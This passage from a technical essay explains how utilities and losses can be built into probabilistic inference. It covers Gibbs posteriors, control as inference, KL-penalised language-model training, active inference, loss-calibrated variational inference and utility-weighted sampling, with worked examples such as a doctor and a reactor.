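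Updating with the weighted log loss can fail to match any probability model. Suppose the hospital used this loss, with weights of 99 and 1 and λ = 1, to choose between hypotheses about how common pneumonia is. If a hypothesis puts the rate at p, exp(−L) is p⁹⁹ for a patient with pneumonia and 1 − p for a patient without. To match a probability model, these two values must sum to one for every p after each is multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on p. Rates of 0% and 100% force both factors to be one, but then the sum for a rate of 50% is barely above a half, so no probability model of patients would lead to this update.

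McAlinn and Takanashi's example concerns the spread σ of measurements around zero. The loss y²/(2σ²) looks like part of a normal likelihood, but it omits the term log σ, which penalises a large spread. Without that term, the loss falls as σ grows, whatever the data.

Outside the special case, the baseline is a default rule instead of a prior belief. The likelihood no longer fixes λ, so the analyst has to choose it and explain how. Z is also no longer the probability of the data under a model, so the usual Bayesian method of comparing models by the ratio of their Zs can mislead. Adding 5 to the loss of every option under one model divides its Z by exp(5λ) but leaves its Gibbs posterior unchanged. Two analysts could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which model the data favour. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by a proper score for their predictions.

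McAlinn and Takanashi also show that a spread-out decision posterior cannot be the only best choice for an agent that judges random rules by their average utility. The doctor, for example, would do better to treat every time than to treat with 60% probability. Randomising is best only for an agent that also penalises departure from its baseline. They justify measuring that departure by KL divergence with the axiom that if two decisions are unrelated, the best rule for one should not depend on the other. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL satisfies this axiom. They accept that it does not apply when the decisions are linked, for example by a shared budget.

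### Planning by assuming success

*Reinforcement learning* means learning to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. *Control as inference*, an approach that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives and reviews, treats this as a problem of working out what probably happened. It adds an imaginary observation, which I will call success, to each step:

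P(success | state, action) = exp(r(state, action))

where r is the reward. A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward can be above zero, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them takes care of that. The agent then supposes that every step succeeded and applies Bayes' theorem to whole *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions:

P(trajectory | success) ∝ P(trajectory) · exp(Σ r)

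where ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of a trajectory depends on the *dynamics*, the chances of each next state given the current state and action. If the dynamics leave nothing to chance and the agent has no prior preference among actions, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest total reward.

This construction satisfies McAlinn and Takanashi's condition because it makes −r the negative log-likelihood of success. But nobody has observed any success. The posterior describes what an agent that had succeeded would probably have done, which can differ from what an agent should do to succeed.

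The difference appears in Levine's equations for the value of an action, which work backwards from the last step. Let V be the value of a state and Q the value of taking an action there. V is log Σ exp(Q), summing over the actions, which is close to the largest Q when the Qs are far apart. If each action has only one possible result, Q is the reward plus the V of the next state, much as in ordinary planning. If chance plays a part,

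Q = r + log E[exp(V of the next state)]

where ordinary planning would have E[V]. Because the exponential grows so fast, one very good result can dominate the average even if terrible results are just as likely.

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that pays +3 or −3 with equal probability. The gamble has an expected reward of 0, so the sure reward is better. But the gamble has the higher value of log E[e^R], at log((e³ + e⁻³)/2) ≈ 2.3, compared with 1 for the sure reward. If we subtract 3 from every reward so that e^R can serve as a probability of "success", the gamble succeeds 50% of the time and the sure reward 14%. If the two options start out equally likely, an agent that conditions on success picks the gamble 79% of the time. Conditioning on success also raises the agent's probability of winning the gamble from 50% to 99.8%.

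The doctor would do no better. With costs of 99 and 1 and a posterior of 5%, treating succeeds with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 · e⁻¹, or 40%, and sending the patient home succeeds with a probability of 95%. The doctor assumes success and sends the patient home, because success then means the patient cannot have had pneumonia. This doctor would treat only patients with a posterior above 39%. If the same preferences are written as gains of 99 and 1, the bias reverses and the doctor treats practically everyone. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change an exponential tilt, but going from costs to gains adds 99 in one state and 1 in the other, which is equivalent to a strong preference for patients to have pneumonia.

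A designer cannot remove the optimism by rescaling the rewards. Levine describes a common variant that divides them by a *temperature* α, so that the chance of success is exp(r/α). Lowering the temperature makes the agent choose more decisively, which in ordinary planning brings it closer to the best action. Here it also makes the agent more optimistic, until it judges each action only by its best possible result. Raising the temperature reduces the optimism but makes the choice nearly random. In the gamble, the agent takes the sure reward at most 51.4% of the time at any temperature.

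Levine traces the problem to an assumption that the agent can influence its luck, at a price that depends on how far it departs from the true dynamics. His repair is to hold the dynamics fixed. Among all the trajectory distributions that use the true dynamics, the agent looks for the one closest in KL divergence to the distribution given success. Only its policy, the probabilities it gives to actions, is free to vary. The agent then maximises

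Σ E[r + entropy of the policy]

where *entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is, and each sum runs over time steps. The value equation becomes Q = r + E[V], with the exponential gone from the average over chance events. The gamble is now worth 0 and the sure reward 1, so at a temperature of 1 the agent takes the sure reward 73% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. For the doctor, the tilt now applies to expected utilities, and writing them as costs or gains makes no difference.

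The agent does not need to know the dynamics, because it can estimate from sampled trajectories how to improve its policy. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system, still identifies a simple shortcoming in the approach as Levine presents it. The paper reinterprets K-learning, an algorithm from 2018, as a modification that gives the statistical inference a principled basis.

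### Tilting a language model

A language model, a program that gives probabilities to texts, chooses every word of its output itself, so there are no chance events for it to be optimistic about. Engineers train language models to produce text that people prefer by combining a reward with a KL penalty:

E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ π₀)

Here x is a text, π₀ is the model before this training and p is the model after it. This is the problem from the start of the section with minus the reward as the loss and 1/β as λ, so the best p is

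π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian posterior. The original model is the prior, and the reward supplies the evidence.

Suppose a model gives a helpful reply 10% of the time, a bland one 60% and a rude one 30%, and the rewards are 2, 1 and −1. Maximising reward alone would make the model give the helpful reply every time. With β = 1 the probabilities become 30%, 66% and 4%, and with β = 0.25 they become 90%, 10% and almost zero.

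Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse onto a single text is a defect of reward maximisation and would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A collapsed model no longer produces varied text, and its probabilities no longer express its uncertainty. They add that a related method, which minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, also works well. From this they conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it moves the model towards a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

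Calling the result a posterior does not make it a belief about the world, because the reward is not an observation. The reward also does not determine β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such choices. They also say it does not yet explain why expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model in one set of experiments. The tilt may partly explain this. If the rewards of the original model's texts follow a normal distribution with variance σ², tilting by exp(λr) raises the average reward by λσ² and produces a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2. The gain is then σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But a real training run need not pass through these tilted distributions.

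The Bayesian result describes where training ends up if it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that practice often differs, because engineers may stop training once the model has moved a certain distance. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty raised the measured reward at a given distance, but not the true reward that this measure stood for. The Bayesian result does not cover early stopping, although *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats it as an implicit KL penalty.

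An agent can also condition on success without any reward training. A decision transformer learns to predict recorded behaviour, such as video game play, and then acts by predicting what a player who went on to win would do next. A commenter on the post *On Goal-Models* calls this a decent agent that takes very little compute, but notes that it does not reliably pick the action most likely to lead to a win. This is because its predictions also depend on the baseline, which is how often players make each move. Suppose 90% of recorded players open with a move that wins 30% of the time, and 10% open with a move that wins 60% of the time. The common move accounts for 27 of every 33 wins, so the model plays it 82% of the time. In a language model, staying close to the baseline keeps the text fluent. The commenter adds that such a model does not represent causes, so it can also choose actions that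 are associated with winning but do not help to bring it about.

### Utility as the length of a description

An agent can turn utilities into probabilities and still rank actions exactly as expected utility does. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2021) defines optimising a system as reducing the number of bits needed to represent its state in a particular encoding. In an efficient code, a state with probability P(s) takes −log₂ P(s) bits. If P(s) is proportional to 2 to the power u(s), a state's code is one bit shorter for each extra unit of utility.

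For the concert organiser, the four outcomes have utilities of 9, 8, 5 and 2, which give code lengths of 0.65, 1.65, 4.65 and 7.65 bits. At a 20% chance of rain, the expected length is 2.25 bits with a tent and 2.05 without one. The difference of 0.2 equals the difference in expected utility, and the organiser does without the tent. The encoding must stay fixed while the organiser's actions change the outcome. A learner who saw many concerts would instead take the outcomes as given and adjust the encoding to fit them.

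Let Q be the distribution of outcomes that an action leads to. The equivalence holds for the expected code length, which is the *cross-entropy* of Q relative to P, −Σ Q(s) · log P(s). This equals KL(Q ‖ P) plus the entropy of Q, so minimising KL divergence instead can lead to a different choice of action when some actions have more uncertain outcomes than others.

An example with two states shows this. State 0 has a utility of 0.001 and state 1 has 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 99% and action B with probability 50%, so A has the higher expected utility. With natural logarithms and exponentials, P gives the two states nearly equal probabilities, 50.025% and 49.975%.

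| Quantity to minimise | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −Σ Q(s) · log P(s) | 0.6927 | 0.6931 | A |
| −Σ P(s) · log Q(s) | 2.31 | 0.69 | B |
| KL(Q ‖ P) | 0.64 | 0.00 | B |
| KL(P ‖ Q) | 1.61 | 0.00 | B |

Swapping P and Q in the cross-entropy reverses the choice. The second row is the form usually used in inference, where P would be the data and Q the model to fit. Both KL divergences favour B, because B's even chance of each state almost exactly matches P. An agent that minimises KL(Q ‖ P) tries to make outcomes occur in the proportions given by P, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility tries to get the best outcome as often as possible.

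The result also depends on the scale of the utilities. KL(Q ‖ P) favours A once the two states differ in utility by more than about 1.3. In decision theory, differences of 0.001 and 10 represent the same preference for state 0, but after exponentiation the first represents a weak preference and the second a strong one.

### Preferences as expectations

*Active inference*, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, builds on this use of probabilities. An active inference agent predicts what it will observe and acts to make those predictions come true. An agent that only avoided surprises could do well by sitting in a dark, silent room, so the theory gives the agent a *preference distribution* P*, which makes good states or observations probable and bad ones improbable. On this view, a goal is the same type of thing as a world model. *On Goal-Models* presents this as attractive for goals such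 as building a great cathedral, where an architect may have a detailed ideal but no meaningful way to score every cathedral that falls short of it.

The agent scores each *policy*, here a sequence of actions, by its *expected free energy*, and lower is better. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, break this score into three parts:

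risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is KL(Q ‖ P*), where Q is the distribution of states the agent expects under the policy. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state, and novelty is how much it expects to learn about the parameters of its world model. Leaving out ambiguity and novelty gives KL control, an existing method, while leaving out risk gives a criterion for designing informative experiments.

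De Vries and colleagues show that an agent can arrive at this score by ordinary variational inference, which means finding the closest approximation to a posterior. The agent must add P* and "epistemic priors", which favour informative policies, to its model. Under the theorem, a single objective covers both exploring and pursuing goals, with a further term that penalises changing beliefs. But the epistemic priors depend on the approximate posterior that the agent is still computing, so the agent could not have held them as beliefs beforehand.

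Some supporters make a stronger claim. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, quotes Da Costa and colleagues as writing that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory", which would make expected utility a special case. Kuhn examines two published comparisons, both set in a T-shaped maze where the agent has two moves. The reward is in the left or right arm, the other arm brings a punishment of −1, and a cue below the junction shows which arm has the reward.

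In the first comparison, the agent cannot leave an arm once it has entered. According to the original study, an expected utility agent is indifferent between checking the cue and staying put. Kuhn replies that such an agent should compare whole plans. Guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and checking the cue first has an expected utility of 1, so the agent checks the cue.

In the second case, the agent can correct a mistake. Guessing yields a total of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and checking the cue yields 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals the reward is indifferent between the two, and the study presents this indifference as a weakness of expected utility. Kuhn points out that economists have long modelled aversion to risk by giving each extra unit of reward less utility than the last, and any agent with such a utility function will check the cue.

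Kuhn's example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The first is 1 km high, and the path up it succeeds with probability 60%. The second is 1.5 km high, and the path up it succeeds with probability 40%. Failure means falling into a chasm, with a reward of 0. An active inference agent with P* proportional to exp(height) is indifferent, because the two options have equal expected heights and equal entropies. A risk-averse expected utility agent prefers the safer mountain.

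That indifference depends on the matching probabilities. If offered a choice between a certain height of 1 km and an even chance of 2 km or 0, the same agent would prefer the gamble because it has 0.69 more entropy. It would even accept a somewhat lower expected height in exchange for the uncertainty. This is the same preference that favoured B over A, and it seems to conflict with the claim that active inference makes agents averse to risk.

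Kuhn then compares the active inference agent with an expected utility agent that incurs a KL penalty for deliberating. He concludes that the two behave exactly alike when both can see the state of the world, and slightly differently when they cannot. The first conclusion needs a strong assumption. With the KL penalty, the best distribution for each mountain tilts that mountain's own probabilities towards greater heights, and the value it achieves is log E[e^height], the optimistic quantity from the gamble. This value is 0.71 for the safer mountain and 0.87 for the taller one, so the agent would climb the taller one. It matches the indifferent active inference agent only because Kuhn replaces the two tilted distributions with one preference distribution that does not depend on the action.

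The subsumption thesis has some merit when the agent can see the state. If P* is proportional to exp(βu), then as β grows, entropy matters less relative to utility, and the agent's choices approach those of an expected utility maximiser. The mathematics allows u to be a risk-averse utility function. Kuhn objects that the physical principles behind active inference seem to rule out utilities that differ between agents. This objection concerns what the theory permits and does not affect the formula, which still needs a value for β.

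### What a preference distribution does to learning

Active inference researchers have paid little attention to how a designer should choose P*. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four choices in a grid of nine tiles. Agents had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, without knowing at first where each move would take them. Six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves reach the goal. A *hard* goal put nearly all the preferred probability on one tile, and a *soft* goal spread it over several according to distance. Each was tested with and without *goal shaping*, in which P* changed at each step to mark out a route instead of describing only the destination. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

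All ten agents with hard goals and shaping succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft goals and shaping took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Agents without shaping learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50 before recovering to at least 60% in most episodes. Among the agents without shaping, those with soft goals did slightly better than those with hard goals.

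The shaped agents succeeded but learned less about the environment, because they settled on one route and had little reason to try any other. The unshaped agents eventually found all six routes and learned more about where each move led. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents would therefore be more robust if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

The risk term helps explain why agents without shaping sometimes preferred sequences that failed. Suppose P* gives the goal tile a probability of 92% and each of the other eight tiles 1%. If the agent is certain that it will be on a wrong tile, the risk at that step is 4.6. If it has no idea where it will be, the risk is only 1.9, because a flat distribution is closer to P* than one with its peak in the wrong place. A familiar route that passes through three wrong tiles before reaching the goal therefore has a total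 risk of about 13.9, compared with 7.6 for four steps at which the agent has no idea where it will be.

The risk term therefore makes unfamiliar sequences attractive, in addition to any explicit reward for novelty. The agent learns something by trying them, which is useful early on, but the attraction comes from its ignorance, not from evidence that the unfamiliar route is good. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs and a large enough reward for the goal tile would take the route it knew.

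## When an agent can only approximate its posterior

An agent with an exact posterior does not need to build its utilities into its beliefs. For any utility function, the evidence affects an action's expected utility only through the posterior q. If the agent's goals change, it combines the same posterior with the new utilities, as the doctor did for the dangerous drug. Weighting q beforehand could not improve its choices.

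Only the exact posterior leads to the best decisions under every utility function. Suppose an approximation gives an event a probability of 4% when the posterior gives it 5%. A ticket that costs 4.5 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens is worth buying, but an agent that relies on the approximation will turn it down.

For most realistic models, nobody can compute the exact posterior. A neural network may have millions of weights, and its posterior covers every combination of them. Statisticians therefore choose a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and look for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by KL divergence. Every member will be wrong somewhere, and KL divergence doesn't depend on which errors would change a decision. Utilities might help by giving those errors more weight.

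### A reactor with two possible temperatures

*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates the problem with a nuclear power plant whose temperature the operator doesn't know. Leaving the plant running above a critical temperature causes a meltdown, while shutting it down incurs a moderate loss at any temperature. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one at dangerous temperatures, and the operator has to approximate it with a single bell curve.

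Suppose the safe peak holds 95% of the probability and is centred on 300 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10. The other 5% is centred on 360 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5. The critical temperature is 345 degrees, and the loss is 100 for a meltdown and 1 for a shutdown. Leaving the plant running has an expected loss of 5, so the operator should shut it down. The table compares three bell curves as choices for the approximation p.

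| Bell curve p | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 345 | Action | KL(q ‖ p) above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest KL(p ‖ q) | 300 | 10 | 0.0003% | keep running | 0.39 |
| Lowest KL(q ‖ p) | 303 | 16.3 | 0.5% | keep running | 0 |
| A wider curve | 303 | 20 | 1.8% | shut down | 0.04 |

KL(p ‖ q) heavily penalises a curve for giving probability to temperatures that the posterior almost rules out, such as those between the two peaks. The best curve by this measure therefore covers only the safe peak. Minimising KL(q ‖ p) gives a curve with the same mean and variance as the posterior, but its upper tail is still too thin. The wider curve fits slightly worse but leads to the right action, because it puts more than 1% of its probability above the critical temperature.

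Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose judging an approximation by its regret. Here the first two curves have a regret of 4 and the third has none. For an agent that only forecasts under log loss, this regret is KL(q ‖ p), so approximations that minimise this divergence also minimise the agent's regret.

### Fitting the approximation and the decision together

Choosing the curve with the lowest regret would require the expected utilities under q, which the agent cannot compute. *Loss-calibrated inference* looks for a substitute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues first turn losses into positive utilities by subtracting them from a constant M that is larger than any loss. They then try to maximise log EU(a), which has the same best action as EU(a). The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so for any approximation p,

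log EU(a) = log Σ p(y) · [q(y) · u(a, y) / p(y)] ≥ Σ p(y) · log u(a, y) − KL(p ‖ q)

The right-hand side is a lower bound that the agent can work with. It needs q only up to a constant factor, and the prior times the likelihood supplies that. The first term favours approximations under which the action does well, and the second keeps p close to the posterior. This is the KL-penalised problem that led to the Gibbs posterior, with q as the baseline, −log u as the loss and λ = 1. The best unrestricted p is therefore the posterior tilted by the utility of the action:

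r(y) = q(y) · u(a, y) / EU(a)

The gap between the two sides of the inequality is KL(p ‖ r). The algorithm starts with an arbitrary decision and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the action fixed and find the p in the simple family that minimises KL(p ‖ r).
2. Keep p fixed and choose the action with the highest Σ p(y) · log u(a, y).

Neither step can lower the bound, and the algorithm stops when the decision no longer changes. But the bound can stop rising before the agent has found the best action, as in the reactor example.

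With M = 101, shutting down has a utility of 100 at any temperature. Keeping the plant running has a utility of 101 if it is safe and 1 if it melts down. Suppose the algorithm starts with the correct decision to shut down. Because the utility of shutting down doesn't depend on temperature, the tilt has no effect, and the first step returns the narrow curve around 300. Under that curve, running the plant has an average log utility of 4.615 and shutting it down 4.605, so the second step switches to running. The next tilt reduces the probability of a meltdown from 5% to 0.05%, and the algorithm settles on running the plant, which is the wrong action.

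The tilt favours states in which the current decision turns out well, so the algorithm resembles the agent that planned by assuming success. The tilt also depends on how the engineer writes the utilities. The engineer could give shutting down a utility of 100 at dangerous temperatures and 1 at safe ones, and running the plant a utility of 1 at dangerous temperatures and 2 at safe ones. This leaves the preferences unchanged, because within each state every action's utility has shifted by the same amount. If the algorithm now starts with shutting down, the tilted probability of danger is 84%, the curve moves to the peak at 360, and the plant stays off. If it starts with running the plant, the tilted probability of danger is 2.6% and the plant stays on.

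The tilt also depends on the size of M. With M at 10,000 instead of 101, the tilted probability of a meltdown in the first version is 4.95%, almost the same as in the posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues note that as M grows, their method turns into ordinary variational inference, which minimises KL(p ‖ q).

They tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 15 labelled points in two classes. They compared it with an ordinary bell-curve approximation and with *expectation propagation*, which fits the posterior one factor at a time to try to keep KL(q ‖ p) low. A score of 0 meant decisions as good as those from the exact posterior, and 1 meant the worst possible. When the loss for a false positive was 0.19 times the loss for a false negative, loss calibration improved the ordinary approximation's score from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation scored 0.0011 without using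 the losses. When the test points came from a different range and the two errors had equal losses, loss calibration sometimes worsened the score, in one case from 0.0157 to 0.0187.

### Calibrating a better approximation

These results suggested adding utilities to expectation propagation. Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, do this by treating the utility as another factor alongside the prior and the data. The algorithm removes this factor before choosing an action, so the utility does not directly weight the approximate posterior used for the choice, but it still influences how the algorithm approximates the other factors.

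In Morais and Pillow's version of the reactor problem, the new method was the only one of four to shut the plant down. Ordinary variational inference, loss-calibrated variational inference and ordinary expectation propagation all left it running. Their utilities favour the new method more than those in the original example, because shutting down a hot reactor has a higher utility than shutting down a cool one.

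The advantage largely disappeared in broader tests. Morais and Pillow simulated 20 datasets for each of several utility functions and ranges of test points, using the same kind of score. With a moderately unequal utility function, the calibrated method scored 0.00006 and the uncalibrated one 0.00010, while both versions of variational inference scored about 0.057. The difference between a calibrated method and its uncalibrated counterpart was never statistically significant. As in 2011, the choice of approximation affected the score far more than the weighting did.

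### Neural networks and continuous decisions

In a *Bayesian neural network*, the weights have a posterior distribution instead of fixed values. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, approximate this posterior by dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that repeated predictions differ. Their method adds one penalty to the usual training loss:

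−Σ log [ Σ u(h, c) · P(c | x, weights) ]

The outer sum is over training inputs x and the inner sum is over classes c. For each input, h is the decision currently estimated to be best. The penalty is large when that decision has low expected utility under the network's predictions. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the decisions.

Cobb and colleagues first used simulated blood tests for diabetes, in which some of the training labels were wrong. Diagnosing a severe case as healthy had the lowest utility. None of the networks diagnosed a sick patient as healthy. The standard network recognised 76% of healthy patients, the loss-calibrated network 90% and a network with class weights only 15%. Cobb and colleagues attribute the 15% to overfitting on the wrong labels. They also applied the utilities when choosing each diagnosis, on top of the class weights, much like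 the doctor who used the factor of 99 twice.

Their second experiment used images of handwritten digits, with extra utility for recognising 3s and 8s. With correct training labels, the networks performed about equally well. With half the labels replaced at random, the loss-calibrated network achieved the highest utility on correctly labelled test images.

The largest experiment involved labelling every pixel of street scenes filmed from a car, with higher utilities for pedestrians, cyclists and cars. It used 367 training images and 233 test images. Choosing the most probable class for each pixel gave the standard network an expected utility of 0.619. Choosing the class with the highest expected utility raised this to 0.676 without changing the network's probabilities. Loss calibration then raised it to 0.685. Most of the improvement therefore came from applying the utilities when choosing.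 Calibration still helped with high-utility classes, raising the overlap between predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area, from 28% to 39% for cars and from 6% to 13% for pedestrians.

When the decision is a number, the agent cannot just compare a few options. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, extend the method to such decisions by estimating the utility term from random samples and adjusting the decisions along with the approximation. Squared error has no upper limit, so no finite M is larger than every loss. They either take M from the losses that an ordinary fit produces, ignoring the highest tenth or so, or use exp(−γ · loss) as the utility. They also show that calibration has the strongest effect when the lowest possible utility is zero, and that multiplying the utilities by a constant then makes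 no difference. Linear weights had the same properties in the doctor's problem.

On a standard statistical model of eight schools, with a loss that discouraged overestimating treatment effects, calibration reduced the average loss on the data used to fit the model by 1%. On records of how often 1,000 people listened to 100 musical artists, the reduction on unseen entries was between 1% and 4%. Ordinary variational inference was about ten times as fast. The music results improved even under squared error, so calibrating a poor approximation to the loss can help even when the loss is symmetric.

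These gains should shrink as data accumulate. *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2019) proves that decisions from both calibrated and ordinary variational inference converge on optimal ones under suitable conditions. Calibration can help only while enough uncertainty remains for the shape of the approximation to affect the decision.

### Correcting decisions after inference

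Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* that an agent that builds utilities into the approximation must recompute its approximate posterior whenever the utilities change, even if it has learned nothing new about the world. They leave the posterior alone and train a separate network to adjust its predictions. They train it to maximise the same kind of bound, with the approximate predictions in place of q. Training needs example inputs but no correct answers for them.

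In a simulated test where missing the rarer class carried ten times the loss of a false alarm, the correction reduced the average loss from 0.019 to 0.016 for variational inference and from 0.018 to 0.017 for a sampling method. The standard deviations across ten trials were around 0.01. Results were better on rotated photographs, where the program could accept a penalty to refer a difficult image to someone who knew the answer. At every referral penalty, the correction gave lower losses than either the uncorrected predictions or a loss-calibrated sampling method.

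The source of this improvement is unclear, because a network trained without correct answers cannot learn which predictions are wrong. If the network could adjust the predictions in any way, the highest value of the bound for each decision would be the log of that decision's expected utility under the uncorrected predictions, so the best decision would be the one those predictions already favoured. The gain may instead come from using one smooth network for all the images, or from the linear approximation to the bound that Vadera and colleagues use in practice.

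Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) do use the correct answers in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Having worked on loss calibration themselves, they describe its improvements as "typically meagre". They instead train a small network to turn a summary of the approximate predictions into a decision. They train it on the losses its decisions actually incur, with a penalty for departing from the decision that standard theory recommends. On the music data, the network clearly outperformed loss-calibrated inference for losses that were linear on each side of zero error.

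This approach restores much of the separation between beliefs and utilities. The approximate posterior stays the same for every user, and only the small network has to change with the loss. If the posterior were exact, the network would have nothing to correct.

### Simulating extreme outcomes more often

An agent may also lack the time to consider every outcome. It can simulate a few and average their utilities, in effect replacing its posterior with a short list of examples. Suppose the reactor's operator simulates ten outcomes of leaving the plant running, drawn from the posterior. If the chance of a meltdown is 5%, all ten will be safe about 60% of the time, and the operator will then leave it running.

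Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, propose that people deal with this problem by *utility-weighted sampling*, simulating outcomes with extreme utilities more often than their probabilities warrant. For a large number of simulations, the best distribution to draw from is

p(y) ∝ q(y) · |u(y) − EU|

where u(y) is the utility of the outcome for the action under consideration. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (2018), a separate analysis, derives this as the limit of a formula for n simulations, which also multiplies by √(1 + 1/(|u(y) − EU| · √n)). Outcomes far from the average matter most because missing them, or drawing them too often, would change the estimate most.

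The agent then has to correct for having drawn them too often. It gives each simulated outcome a weight of w = q(y)/p(y) and estimates the expected utility as

Σ w · u(y) / Σ w, summing over the simulated outcomes

For the operator, a meltdown has a utility of −100 and a safe outcome 0, so the expected utility is −5. Multiplying each outcome's probability by the distance of its utility from −5 gives 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 for a meltdown and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 for a safe outcome. Half of the simulations should therefore be meltdowns. Each meltdown has a weight of 0.1 and each safe outcome a weight of 1.9, so five of each gives an estimate of exactly −5. The operator now makes the wrong decision only if fewer than two of the ten simulations are meltdowns, which happens about 1% of the time instead of 60%.

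The formula is somewhat circular, because the agent needs the expected utility to decide what to simulate, so it would have to start from a rough guess. The correction is also imperfect in small samples. With ten simulations the operator's estimate averages −6.2, and with two it averages −27.5, as if the chance of a meltdown were 27.5%. A hurried agent therefore overweights the disaster even though it corrects for the way it sampled. Its estimates vary less than they would with ordinary sampling when it runs ten simulations (a standard deviation of 5.4 instead of 6.9), but more when it runs two (42 instead of 15).

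### Evidence from people

In the talk *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) give the example that 38% of Americans said the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less likely to travel overseas. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) cite earlier studies in which people overestimated the probability of terrorism and other threats. The usual explanation is that people judge an event's probability by how easily it comes to mind. Utility-weighted sampling offers a reason why extreme events should come to mind easily. Someone who judged the frequency of meltdowns by counting the operator's simulations, without applying the weights, would put it at 50%. According to Lieder and colleagues, the model also accounts for biases in memory, in choices where people read the probabilities and in choices where they learn them from experience.

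*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), however, describes the *under*weighting of rare events as one of the most robust findings about people who learn from repeated choices. Ordinary sampling could produce this pattern, since most small samples contain no rare events. The two findings need not conflict, because utility-weighted sampling predicts that people overweight extreme outcomes, whatever their probability, and rare events are not always extreme.

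People may also overweight rare events for reasons unrelated to utility. Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, point out that an experimenter knows the probabilities, while a participant may have to estimate them from limited observations. A participant who allows for this uncertainty will give rare events more weight than the experimenter does and common events less. This looks like a bias only to someone who knows the probabilities. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how bad a rare outcome is while keeping its probability and the participant's information fixed. The weight given to the outcome should change under utility-weighted sampling, but not if uncertainty about probabilities is the only cause.

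### One approximation, two decisions

An approximation made for one decision can lead to the wrong action in another, even if it led to the right action in the first. Suppose the reactor has a second problem. Below 270 degrees its turbine may stall, which would mean a loss of 100, and taking a precaution against this means a loss of 1. The exact posterior gives such temperatures a probability of 0.13%, so the precaution is not worth taking. The wide bell curve that correctly led to a shutdown gives them 5%, so an operator relying on it would take the precaution. The narrow curve that understated the risk of meltdown gives them 0.13% and leads to the right decision here.

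The operator's ten simulations have the same limitation. Half of them are devoted to meltdowns, so only about five remain for comparing the plant's output at different safe temperatures. The weights keep the meltdowns from distorting that comparison much, but it is still less detailed than it would be if all ten simulations covered safe temperatures.

An agent that knows its utilities in advance and faces the same kind of decision many times may reasonably accept this trade-off. The same reasoning motivates weighted training of classifiers and fitting models of an environment to the values they must predict. The experiments suggest that an agent whose goals may change should first improve its approximation of the posterior. Doing so helped more than weighting in both the 2011 and 2022 tests, and a better approximation remains useful when the utilities are different.

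## Should a predictor be trained on its user's costs?

Engineers who build a user's costs into a training loss expect the program to act on those costs. Many also expect it to learn more of what the user needs to know, because the loss penalises it most for the errors that do the most harm. Autor and colleagues call this second expectation the "aligned learning premise", and their experiments contradict it.

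They explain the failure by separating two things the program learns at once in training: how to tell cases apart and what number to report for each. Weights of 99 and 1 lead to the right report for any given posterior, but they can also reduce what the program gains from telling cases apart.

### What a program gains by learning

Let w₁ be the weight on pneumonia and w₀ the weight on everything else. If the program gives a patient the best report r for a posterior q, its expected loss is

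H(q) = −w₁ · q · log r − w₀ · (1 − q) · log(1 − r), where r = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

Since r is already the best report, a slight change in it has no effect on the expected loss, and the slope of H comes only from the change in q:

H′(q) = −w₁ · log r + w₀ · log(1 − r)

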